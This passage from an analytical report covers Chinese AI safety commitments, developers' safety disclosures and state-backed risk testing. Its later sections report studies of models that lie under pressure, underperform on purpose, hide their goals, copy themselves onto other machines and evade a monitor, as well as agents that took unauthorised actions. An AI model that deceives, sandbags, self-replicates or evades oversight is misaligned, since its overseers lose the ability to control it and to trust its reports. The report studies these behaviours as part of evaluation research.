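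Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when the government wanted AI to strengthen the economy and was trying to reassure companies after its crackdown on the technology industry. This is plausible, but CAICT has not explained its choice.

The Seoul commitments at least give outsiders something specific to check, but their thresholds have not guaranteed good conduct elsewhere either. In October 2025, AI Frontiers described compliance with the commitments as patchy around the world and said that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. A month later, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, had published a safety framework and was still implementing it. It gave OpenAI the same rating, and found it unclear how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs. The two assessments of Zhipu may differ mainly in how much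 credit they give for a framework that is still being implemented.

### Whether "safety" means political control

The vagueness of the testing commitment also allows a very different reading of the whole pledge. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Western researchers were too quick to see a shared concern about catastrophe. Ten of the 17 signatories had input into the national standard for testing chatbots, which lists violations of "core socialist values" first among its risks. On this view, the companies understood *anquan* in the pledge much as they did in the standard, with political security first.

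The China Media Project asked three approved models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored ones. When asked separately about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model denied that there had been any such process.

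The test shows that companies that signed the pledge also censor their models, as the law requires, but not that they promised to do so in December 2024. The pledge does not mention socialist values, and most of its detail concerns data theft, faulty infrastructure and unreliable products. CAICT also referred companies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, which it would not have needed to do for advice on political content.

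But the criticism exposes a weakness, because the companies did not say which dangers they would test for. A company could therefore present the red-teaming it already does for the CAC as proof that it has kept its promise. Much of CAICT's testing for the alliance also concerns content, but its 2026 report draws mostly on foreign groups such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research when it discusses ways to test whether a model deceives its developers.

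### The July 2025 framework

CAICT presented a revised text with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID at CnAISDA's plenary in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The bilingual version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), keeps the first five commitments almost unchanged, rewrites the sixth and adds a seventh.

Under the new sixth commitment, companies are to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios" (高危场景). The text does not specify these fields or scenarios, and it does not name weapons of mass destruction, although CAICT's head warned about them at the same plenary. The revision also removed the references to agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements", which were the framework's only words about AI that is hard to control.

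| | December 2024 | July 2025 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for severe risk | No, only "baselines" | No, only "baselines" | Yes |
| Promise to withhold a model | No | No | Yes, if safeguards fail |
| Published safety framework | No | No | Yes, by February 2025 |
| Outside testers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Dangerous misuse | Not mentioned | Yes, undefined | Yes, as part of "severe risks" |
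| AI that is hard to control | "Uncontrollable elements" | Not mentioned | Not named, but "severe risks" could include it |
| Open-source releases | "Appropriate" measures | "Appropriate" measures | Not mentioned |

The seventh commitment is to international cooperation. The companies agree to take part in global discussions of AI safety and share what they have learned about identifying, assessing and preventing risks. They also agree to teach the public about AI and offer training, to narrow the gap between those who have the technology and those who don't. This commitment fits China's diplomacy well and requires little of the companies. It might still be useful if it led Chinese developers to share test methods with foreign ones, but the text does not require them to share any particular results.

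Some of the wording suggests that CAICT had foreign readers in mind. The Chinese introduction says that self-discipline is essential for winning the trust of society (社会信任), which became "the trust of the international community" in the English version.

In the December text, "we" refers to the companies. According to the July introduction, the commitments were launched by the members of CnAISDA, which are universities, laboratories and think tanks. This makes it hard to say who has promised to follow the new version. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments. A reader commented under the article that this was misleading because the July text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign. The reader added that DeepSeek was among the companies that had just disclosed how they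 carried out the first version.

CAICT's later account is more consistent with the reader's view. In January 2026 it said 22 companies had signed the December commitments but gave no number for the July framework. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had turned against the pledge. But if no company has separately signed the framework, its new promises on misuse and cooperation are so far only what CAICT hopes the industry will do.

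### How CAICT checked compliance

CAICT first asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used to test models. It wanted to compile good practices for the rest of the industry. In July 2025, CAICT and the AIIA opened a website presenting 43 practices, and CAICT says that 18 companies had made disclosures. The practices covered the right subjects, namely team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. But if each of the 18 companies had described one practice for each of the six commitments, there would have been 108 entries.

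The entries are also short. Concordia AI found them "relatively generic" and thought they gave no detailed insight into what any individual company did. So the disclosure exercise produced more than a list of signatures, but outsiders could not use it to tell which companies were careful.

At the July launch, CAICT said it would put the framework into practice through further disclosure and "test verification" (测试验证). There is no sign that the verification had happened by January 2026, so readers still had only the companies' word for the 43 practices. In its report that month, CAICT said that testing would help ensure that companies' disclosures were true, but described it as something the industry could do in future, perhaps with regulatory sandboxes or outside partners. It gave the example of a pilot scheme in Singapore, in which companies from several countries had their AI systems tested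 under a common framework and the organisers published a report.

CAICT has tests it could use to check the commitments. With more than 30 other organisations, it runs the AI Safety Benchmark, which has over a million test items and, since a 2025 revision, a category for frontier risks. CAICT is also leading work on an industry standard for how companies manage AI risk, which could make it possible to audit the commitment on safety teams. But it has not presented the benchmark or the standard as a way to check whether particular signatories kept their promises.

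CAICT would also have a conflict of interest as a verifier. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes it as central to standard-setting, safety evaluations and corporate commitments. CAICT wrote the pledge, recruited the signatories and runs the secretariat of their industry alliance. In its 2026 report, it thanks Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and China Mobile for their help. This position gives CAICT good access to companies, but it would also embarrass itself by announcing that its pledge had failed.

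Researchers can check some promises without an official verifier. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) scored 16 companies on eight promises made in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed about their behaviour. Researchers could try the same with the Chinese pledge, but they would have little evidence if companies published only the summaries on CAICT's website.

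*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an August 2026 article by a Tsinghua University scholar, makes the general case for verification (Dong, 2026). It begins with British government tests in which agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unauthorised actions.

### How voluntary the pledge is

The pledge is not legally binding. It has no penalties, no complaints procedure and no rule for expelling a company that violates it. The CAC is not a party to it.

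Singer nevertheless thinks the pledge carries more weight than a similar document would in the West, because CAICT belongs to MIIT and Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and an industry pledge on self-discipline, which Singer says became the foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that remember this might treat the 2024 commitments as an early draft of future law and prepare for it.

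The earlier pledge did become law, but that doesn't prove companies obeyed it beforehand. The pledge also covered technologies that directly affect what the Chinese public sees, which the party was always likely to regulate. The case for turning promises about frontier risk into law is less obvious to a government that wants its developers to catch up with American ones.

Companies may also have signed because the state expected them to. Neither Singer nor Concordia AI reports any pressure, but officials would hardly need to threaten a company whose industry they regulate. China Mobile and China Telecom are state-owned, so a refusal from either would have been surprising. The five companies that joined in 2025 also fit this explanation, since phone makers and network security firms have little frontier risk of their own to manage. But Moonshot was on neither list, so the state can't have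 expected the same of every company. Zhipu had also accepted stricter terms in Seoul seven months before CAICT's pledge existed.

If the companies signed mainly because officials expected them to, their signatures are little evidence of how worried they are. But the pledge would then be more useful to MIIT, because companies that sign to please a ministry will probably also answer its questions. So far CAICT has asked them to describe their teams and procedures, and 18 companies have done so. It could ask in the same way for risk thresholds or the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

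## What Chinese developers disclosed when they released models

Chinese developers have rarely published safety test results for the models they release. The American research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found published results for 31 (3.6%). Only nine models (1.1%) had results by the day of launch. Some of these companies then became more open or more cautious. Tencent published a long safety report on its Hy4 model in November 2026, and by the start of December DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba had each tested, restricted or held back a recent model.

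### The count of 857 releases

SemiAnalysis published its count in *Beijing will not pace the frontier* in October 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* lists the nine companies as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. All but Moonshot and StepFun had signed CAICT's safety commitments, which include telling the public about each model's limitations and risks.

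For each model, the researchers recorded its release date, its licence, and whether people could download its weights. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a safety result on that particular model. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), they accepted either a figure or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities, or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They did not accept a general statement that the company had trained or tested the model for safety.

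A single toxicity score would be enough to meet this low standard, and few of the 31 results are likely to provide much information about catastrophic risk. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three main dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control).

The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information too vague to count. Of the 31 models with proper results, 22 got them only after launch. Late results are still useful for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can fix or withdraw the model. They are much less useful for an open-weight model that thousands of people may already have downloaded.

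SemiAnalysis's figures also allow a comparison between the four large technology companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu) and the five start-ups. The last two rows of the table give the averages per company.

| | Four large companies | Five start-ups | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 540 | 317 | 857 |
| Releases with a safety result | 11 | 20 | 31 |
| Share with a result | 2.0% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
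| Average releases per company | 135 | 63 | 95 |
| Average results per company | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The average start-up published about one and a half times as many results as the average large company. The gap is wider as a share of releases, where the start-ups' figure is three times as high, because each large company released about twice as many models.

Many of those releases are different sizes or special-purpose versions of the same model, and SemiAnalysis counted each one separately. It did not apply a flagship's test results to its smaller versions. A company that released a model in eight sizes and published a thorough test of only the largest would have a disclosure rate of 12.5%, while a competitor that published the same test for its only model would score 100%. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by these rates because developers name and divide their models differently.

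Variants are still worth counting because shrinking a model or training it further can weaken its safeguards, so a test of one version may not hold for another. A more generous method would not change the overall finding much. If each of the 31 results had also covered four other variants, the share would rise to 18%, and about 700 releases would still have no result. The sample also includes 116 research models, which a company might reasonably treat more casually than its products. Leaving them out would raise the rate to 4.2% at most.

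### Tests that nobody published

The companies may still have tested their models. The CAC's approval process requires tests of public chatbots, so companies almost certainly have unpublished results for some of the 813 models, though mostly about political and other illegal content.

DeepSeek never published results from the tests for self-replication and cyberattacks that it reportedly ran. According to Arab48, the company does say in a public document on how it trains its models that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks and is developing internal systems for managing risk. SemiAnalysis gave no credit for such statements because a reader can't tell which model they cover or whether it passed.

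SemiAnalysis measured how much an outsider can check. It did not run the same count on American developers, so its figures cannot show how far behind Chinese companies are. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some of their major launches. But they too would probably fall well short of 100% if every variant since 2021 were counted.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

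The *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers a better comparison with foreign companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published it in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, three of them Chinese. The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, using company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies. The experts graded the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Staff averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores, using the American scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

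The panel included Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The staff explained China's regulatory system to reviewers so they would not judge Chinese companies only by the Western custom of publishing voluntary policies. For comparison, the table includes Anthropic, which had the highest overall score.

| | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
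| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| **Overall** | **D- (0.88)** | **D- (0.87)** | **F (0.47)** | **C+ (2.66)** |

Two companies from outside China, Elon Musk's xAI (0.65) and France's Mistral (0.33), also failed. Zhipu and Alibaba both scored higher than xAI.

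The three F grades for risk assessment are the most relevant to disclosure because this domain covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. Reviewers found that the Chinese companies offered "little to no substance to assess", which fits SemiAnalysis's finding that none had published a full set of dangerous-capability tests.

For safety frameworks, Zhipu and Alibaba earned a little credit for having dedicated safety teams and for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". The Institute found that none of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework. This conflicts with its own record of November 2025, which listed Zhipu as having one. The reviewers may have required more of a framework than the Institute's staff did.

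The Institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to China's regulations rather than to independent leadership on safety. One reviewer described leaving the matter entirely to the government as "complete passivity" in the face of existential risk. The criticism is fair but incomplete, because a Chinese company has less freedom than an American one to announce its own policy on a subject the party considers a matter of national security.

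The Chinese companies did best on current harms, a domain that includes performance on standard safety benchmarks. Alibaba's models scored better than reviewers expected, and the company was more open than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. Zhipu was the most transparent of the three overall and the only one to answer the Institute's survey.

Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Zhipu's grade had fallen from a D to a D- and DeepSeek's from a D to an F, while Alibaba's was unchanged. The lower grades are weak evidence that either company became less careful, because the Institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer had joined the panel.

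The Institute admits that it relies mainly on public information and often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. A careful but secretive company may therefore get much the same grade as a careless one. Because companies that disclose little score lower in both the index and SemiAnalysis's count, the two are not independent evidence that Chinese companies neglect safety.

### Tencent's Hy4

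Tencent was not in the index, but it later made the most detailed disclosure of the autumn. When it launched Hy4 on 4 November, Tencent (2026) promised to release the model's weights and system cards "in the coming days". A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The weights and system cards came out on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

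The 16-day gap was useful because Tencent could still have changed or withdrawn Hy4 while people could use it only through services such as Tencent's cloud and workplace apps. Tencent could no longer do so once the weights were public.

Tencent tried to reduce the danger of cyberattacks by limiting what the model learned. IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放* reports that the training data included material on repairing software flaws and on writing proofs of concept, short programs that show a flaw is real. Tencent removed material on exploiting flaws, breaking into systems, and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form). Defence and attack are hard to separate here, because a proof of concept is often an attacker's first step too. Two of Tencent's own security laboratories, Xuanwu and Keen, then audited the model and found no obvious risk from its offensive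 capabilities.

Tencent concluded that Hy4 could not make harmful biology experiments meaningfully easier, according to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. The model knows a lot about biology but is worse than some of the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments (UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*). An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo* reports that Tencent placed Hy4 well below the company's own threshold for high biological risk.

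Tencent's threshold goes beyond the loose "baselines" of the 2024 pledge. The threshold's value depends on where Tencent has set it and what the company would do if a model crossed it.

Outside testing was the most novel part of Tencent's disclosure. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that the 81-page system card includes independent third-party evaluations of frontier risks, and that Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to publish any. She does not name the evaluators or give their findings. The Xuanwu and Keen audits would not qualify as third-party evaluations, since both laboratories belong to Tencent.

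All these results apply to Hy4 as Tencent released it. The licence lets anyone modify the model, and Tencent provides resources for training it further. Someone with hacking material could try to teach Hy4 what Tencent left out. That takes more skill and money than persuading a chatbot to drop a refusal. The filtering will therefore probably stop casual misuse, but it is a weak defence against a well-funded hacking group.

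Hy4 also shows how a company that has improved would fare under SemiAnalysis's way of counting. Tencent had released a preview version with the same number of parameters in August, roughly three months before the system card. The preview had helped improve its own training methods and data, which Tencent called an "early-stage recursive self-improvement loop". On 17 November the company launched Hy4 flash, a smaller and cheaper version, and it released the weights on 19 November, the day before Hy4's system card appeared. Tencent said that Hy4 flash slightly outperformed the August preview, but its announcement gave figures only for cost, speed and quality and included no safety results.

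Under SemiAnalysis's rules, Hy4 would count as a disclosure, but the preview and Hy4 flash would not unless Tencent published separate results for them. Without those results, Tencent's disclosure rate would be one in three. If SemiAnalysis counted only the flagship of each generation, the rate would be 100%.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba

Thorbecke cites measures by four other companies as signs that Chinese developers are taking safety more seriously. She describes what each company did but gives no test results.

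| Model | Measure | Who tested the model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Assessment of whether the model could escape human control | An outside organisation, which she does not name |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced cyber capabilities | No test described |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | Security reviews, then release of the weights in stages | Zhipu |
| Alibaba's latest flagship | New guardrails; the more powerful version stayed closed | No test described |

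**DeepSeek** hired outsiders to assess the danger that Chinese companies had said least about in public. The value of such an assessment depends on how much access the developer allows. Assessors who see only the finished chatbot learn less than those who can also test the model without its safeguards. Paying assessors can also be a problem. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers, and thought this limited the testers' independence. Until someone publishes the findings and explains how the assessors worked, the disclosure mainly shows that DeepSeek was willing to seek an outside assessment.

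Moonshot limited the offensive cyber capabilities of its newest model in October, a month before Hy4 came out, although it had not signed the 2024 pledge. Outsiders would need to compare the model with an earlier or unrestricted version to judge how much difference the limits made.

Zhipu reviewed GLM-5.3 and then released the weights for download in stages. A staged release gives a developer time to learn from early users and stop if something goes wrong. This benefit ends with the last stage because anyone can then run and modify the model.

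Alibaba may have imposed the most effective restriction by keeping its best model closed. A closed model runs on the company's own servers, so Alibaba can watch for misuse, block users and change the safeguards after launch. But a company might also keep its best model closed to make customers pay for it, and Thorbecke does not report Alibaba's reasons.

Thorbecke contrasts these measures with SemiAnalysis's 3.6%, but only Tencent's system card clearly meets SemiAnalysis's definition of a disclosure. The definition requires published test results, which excludes restrictions and assessments whose findings remain private. Chinese developers released models more cautiously in the autumn of 2026, but by that standard only Tencent clearly became more open.

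### Why developers changed course

Tencent's explanation is that it recognises the dangers of advanced cyber and biological capabilities and wants "a more responsible approach to model training, open-sourcing, and release" (Reuters, 2026). Remarks by Yao Shunyu, the company's chief AI scientist (not the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao), give some reason to believe this. A few days after the launch, he told a conference in Hong Kong that AI's cyber abilities, and soon its biological ones, would make real harm quite possible. He said that all companies with open models, including Chinese ones, needed to take this seriously. He also thought biological risk might be harder to control than cyber risk, because it is harder to tell legitimate research from misuse. Safety was a selling point of the product Tencent had just launched, but Yao had little need to volunteer that open models might soon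 be dangerous.

Other pressures probably helped turn such worries into action. AI agents from American and Chinese companies acted outside their instructions in 2026, and in October Tencent disclosed that its own agents had browsed the web in ways it had not intended. Public alarm about hacking may explain why Tencent and Moonshot focused on cyber capabilities. But Tencent probably chose most of Hy4's training data before October, so its own incident was probably not the original reason for the filtering.

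Regulators did not order any of this, as far as is known, and Chinese law does not require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities or publish the results. Yet Graylin and colleagues found in the summer of 2026 that Chinese frontier developers generally treated safety as compliance rather than a research priority of their own. Companies with that attitude would probably act when they expected new rules, and in 2026 they had reason to expect them. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report from July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Later that month, Xi Jinping called for AI to always remain under human control.

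Limits on foreign access would hurt companies that have built their reputation abroad on free downloads. A system card or a staged release is a fairly easy way for them to show officials that they can manage the risk themselves. No company has given this as its reason, but it would explain why several of them took these steps within a few months of each other.

Foreign customers may also have influenced these disclosures. Tencent put Hy4's weights on two Chinese platforms and on GitHub and Hugging Face, which developers around the world use. Foreign businesses that can read system cards for American models may well want them for Chinese models too. But Chinese companies had offered models to foreign users for years while publishing almost no safety results, so this explanation works only if customers have recently become more demanding, and there is little direct evidence of that.

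The evidence for imitation is better. The system card is an American format, and IT之家 printed the English term next to the Chinese one. Yao worked at OpenAI, where he contributed to two of its agents, before he joined Tencent in 2025. He would have known how American companies report on their models, and he was senior enough at Tencent to introduce the practice. Chinese companies may also imitate each other, since a developer that publishes nothing looks worse once a direct competitor has published 81 pages.

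So Tencent probably modeled the form of its disclosure on those of American companies, while the expectation of new rules best explains the timing of the wider change. The companies' less prominent releases will make it easier to judge how much of that change came from real concern about misuse. Tencent recommends Hy4 flash for most everyday tasks, so a safety report on that model would be relevant to more users than the one on its flagship.

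## Risk tests by state-backed laboratories

Anyone can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission, and several Chinese institutions do. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and Fudan University have studied whether models can carry out cyberattacks, help people make weapons, deceive their operators or copy themselves onto other computers. Two bodies linked to MIIT focus more on harmful content, reliability and ordinary security. None of these institutions is known to have the power to stop a model's release.

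### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a method for judging how dangerous a model is and what its developer should do about it. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the method to 18 models. Eight came from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, nine from American companies, and one from France's Mistral. The laboratory also builds models but included none of its own.

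For each danger, the testers consider where people use the model, who or what might cause the harm, and what the model can do. A model that can write working attack code, for example, is a bigger threat as an agent with internet access than in a chat window. The laboratory uses this analysis to set red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept. It also sets yellow lines, which are concrete scenarios that could lead to those outcomes and so serve as early warnings.

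The lines create three zones. A developer can release a model in the green zone as usual and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model reaches the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough.

The 17 companies that signed CAICT's pledge in 2024 did not accept any such rule, and the framework doesn't bind them. The laboratory describes the framework's limits as preliminary. The framework also follows what the laboratory calls the "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety and capability should advance together, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph. This is close to the official formula of equal emphasis on development and security.

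### What the laboratory found

No model crossed a red line. The table gives the results by area. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer.

| Area | What the laboratory tested | Result in July 2025 | New tests in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking puzzles; carrying out an attack alone | All models below the yellow line | Yes |
| Biology and chemistry | Correcting laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge; refusing dangerous requests | Most models possibly in the yellow zone | No |
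| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most models in the yellow zone | Yes |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to share the developer's goal while pursuing another | All models below the yellow line | Yes |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy on another machine without supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
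| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone | No |

The laboratory gave no zone for collusion because that risk depends on more than a model's capability.

The results are least reassuring for biology and chemistry, where the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. It said a firmer conclusion would need more detailed work on how an attack might happen. Its tests of refusals are of limited use for the 13 open-weight models, because someone who downloads one can train the refusals away.

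The label "uncontrolled AI research" is a little misleading because the laboratory tested whether models hide their goals. A model can score low on that test and still be good at AI research, so the low result does not show that models were far from automating their developers' work.

Newer models had gradually worse safety scores than older ones in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, a trend that the zones do not show. No model had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence.

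Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), all from the same laboratory, updated the tests in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The update covered 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese but none from DeepSeek. In the hacking puzzles, the models solved easy and moderately difficult problems, but they failed when a task needed long planning and rarely recovered from mistakes. The laboratory stopped adding models on 31 January 2026, so later models may not have these limits.

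Some of the new findings concern how a safe model can become unsafe. Liu and colleagues found that if 1–5% of a model's training data was flawed, the model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects. Agents that extended their own memory and tools sometimes began to behave unsafely, and written safety reminders gave only superficial protection. But agents that talked to each other on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe.

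One of the remedies the researchers tested, a training method, reduced the shift in opinion under persuasion by up to 62% without reducing the models' general capabilities. It seems to make models harder to persuade, which would do little to protect people from manipulation by a model.

The 2026 update is less useful for warning of risks than the first edition. Liu and colleagues left zone ratings out of their overview of the results, so it doesn't show whether the newer models had moved closer to a red line. They also ran no new tests in biology and chemistry, where the laboratory had been least sure of its earlier result.

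### Measuring the components of loss of control

In autumn 2026 a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models. According to Thorbecke, it found that the basic components of loss of control were already present and measurable. She does not name the laboratory or the models, describe the tests, or give failure rates. A "component" could be anything from a model detecting that it is in a test to a model switching off its monitor, and the second is far more alarming. Her account therefore supports only the weak conclusion that at least some precursors exist in models anyone can download.

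In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that such systems could already copy themselves. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had judged the risk of self-replication minimal for their own models. Four months later, Shanghai AI Laboratory also reached a less alarming conclusion than the Fudan team, perhaps because it set a higher threshold for concern.

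Three of the Fudan researchers later helped develop a less laborious way of testing agents, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AutoControl Arena*. Building each test environment by hand takes a lot of work. A language model can simulate the environment instead, but the simulation may become inconsistent, for instance by still including a file that the agent has deleted. The team therefore keeps the fixed facts in program code and uses language models to generate the rest. Thorbecke does not say whether the same people carried out the five-model study.

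A separate study from Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a CnAISDA member, shows in detail how such measurement can work. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) borrow from criminology the idea that harm requires motive, ability and weak control. They divide loss of control into three factors:

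- **Misaligned motive (M):** curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and flattery.
- **Harm-enabling capability (C):** acting without human help, cyberattacks, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.
- **Monitoring evasion (E):** awareness of the situation, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion and sabotage.

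The researchers measured these 13 aspects with 29 tasks and multiplied the three factor scores:

loss-of-control score = M × C × E

The factors are multiplied, so a low score on any one of them makes the overall score low. For example, a model that scores 0.5 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.1 for evasion has an overall score of 0.04. If its evasion score rises to 0.5, the overall score rises fivefold to 0.2, even though the model is no more capable of harm.

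Huang and colleagues then checked whether the score predicted bad behaviour in simulations. They wrote 20 scenarios, each combining one motive, one capability and one form of evasion, and made 20 versions of each. A run counted as a failure only if the agent completed the harmful task and the monitor, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, missed it.

Across 13 models, ten of them Chinese, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. For single models in single scenarios it fell to 0.57, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. The score is therefore better at ranking models than at predicting what a model will do in a particular situation. The check is also somewhat circular, because the researchers built the scenarios from the same aspects that make up the score. A stronger monitor might also have caught more of the failures.

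OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini failed more often, which the researchers attribute to a difference in how well the two evaded monitoring. When Alibaba's Qwen models reasoned step by step, they became more capable and their misaligned motives became stronger. This fits Shanghai AI Laboratory's earlier finding that the models in the yellow zone for deception and self-replication were reasoning models. Huang and colleagues could also reduce failures by training a model on its weaknesses or monitoring it for them.

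### The benchmarks linked to MIIT

CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark of April 2024 mostly covered content and data, but it also included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", two topics closer to loss of control.

CAICT maintained the benchmark better than most Chinese groups maintained theirs. In mid-2025 Jeff Ding, an American political scientist, compared three Chinese benchmarks in *Abandoned?*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. CAICT published new results every quarter. The developers of SuperCLUE-Safety had last updated it in January 2024. Flames, a test of models' values by Shanghai AI Laboratory and a Fudan research group, had not changed since December 2023.

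CAICT tested 15 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu for their safety in writing computer code, and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". In another test, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced 200% more harmful content when testers tried to manipulate it. Ding had thought that CAICT's tests were becoming narrower, because its results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. He withdrew this in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* after finding the tests on computer code.

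CAICT published these unflattering results but kept most of them anonymous, so customers can't find out which reasoning model did so badly. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, and their participation is one reason the benchmark has survived. But anonymity also removes most of the public pressure on companies to improve.

CAICT invited companies to register for another round in June and July 2026, though a company that expects to do badly can choose not to. CAICT planned to issue certificates and publish results afterwards. The planned tests covered coding models, AI smartphones and automated testing by agents, among other things.

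In July 2026 another MIIT body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, started work on a second benchmark. The centre argued that existing frameworks did not meet the needs of safety governance and that companies needed a standard platform to help them comply with the rules (Chen 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). It was still recruiting companies and experts, and planned to test content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness.

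The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories. The national standard for testing chatbots has the same numbers of each, so the centre has probably adopted its list. If it has, the benchmark will omit weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as the standard does, and will mainly help companies pass the CAC's review.

### Who pays for the tests and who oversees them

The state stands behind nearly all of this work, but different parts of it are responsible for different testers.

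| Tester | Funding and oversight | Possible conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed | Develops its own models |
| Tsinghua and Fudan | Public universities | Depend on the state for funds |
| CAICT | MIIT | Also runs the industry alliance and its pledge |
| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | MIIT | Recruits companies to help build the test |
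| Concordia AI | Private social enterprise | Works with the laboratory and with a developer |

The institutions can be hard to tell apart. For example, *ForesightSafety Bench*, the paper on the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance's tests, lists five affiliations (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They include a second Beijing laboratory, a unit of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the academy's university. Zeng Yi, who leads the institute, belongs to all five.

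These researchers have tested Chinese models and published worrying results about them despite receiving state money. The lack of any requirement to act on their findings is a bigger weakness than their funding. Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming of frontier models. The rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government. If Shanghai AI Laboratory placed a model in the red zone, its developer would have no known legal duty to suspend it.

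### Concordia AI's independence

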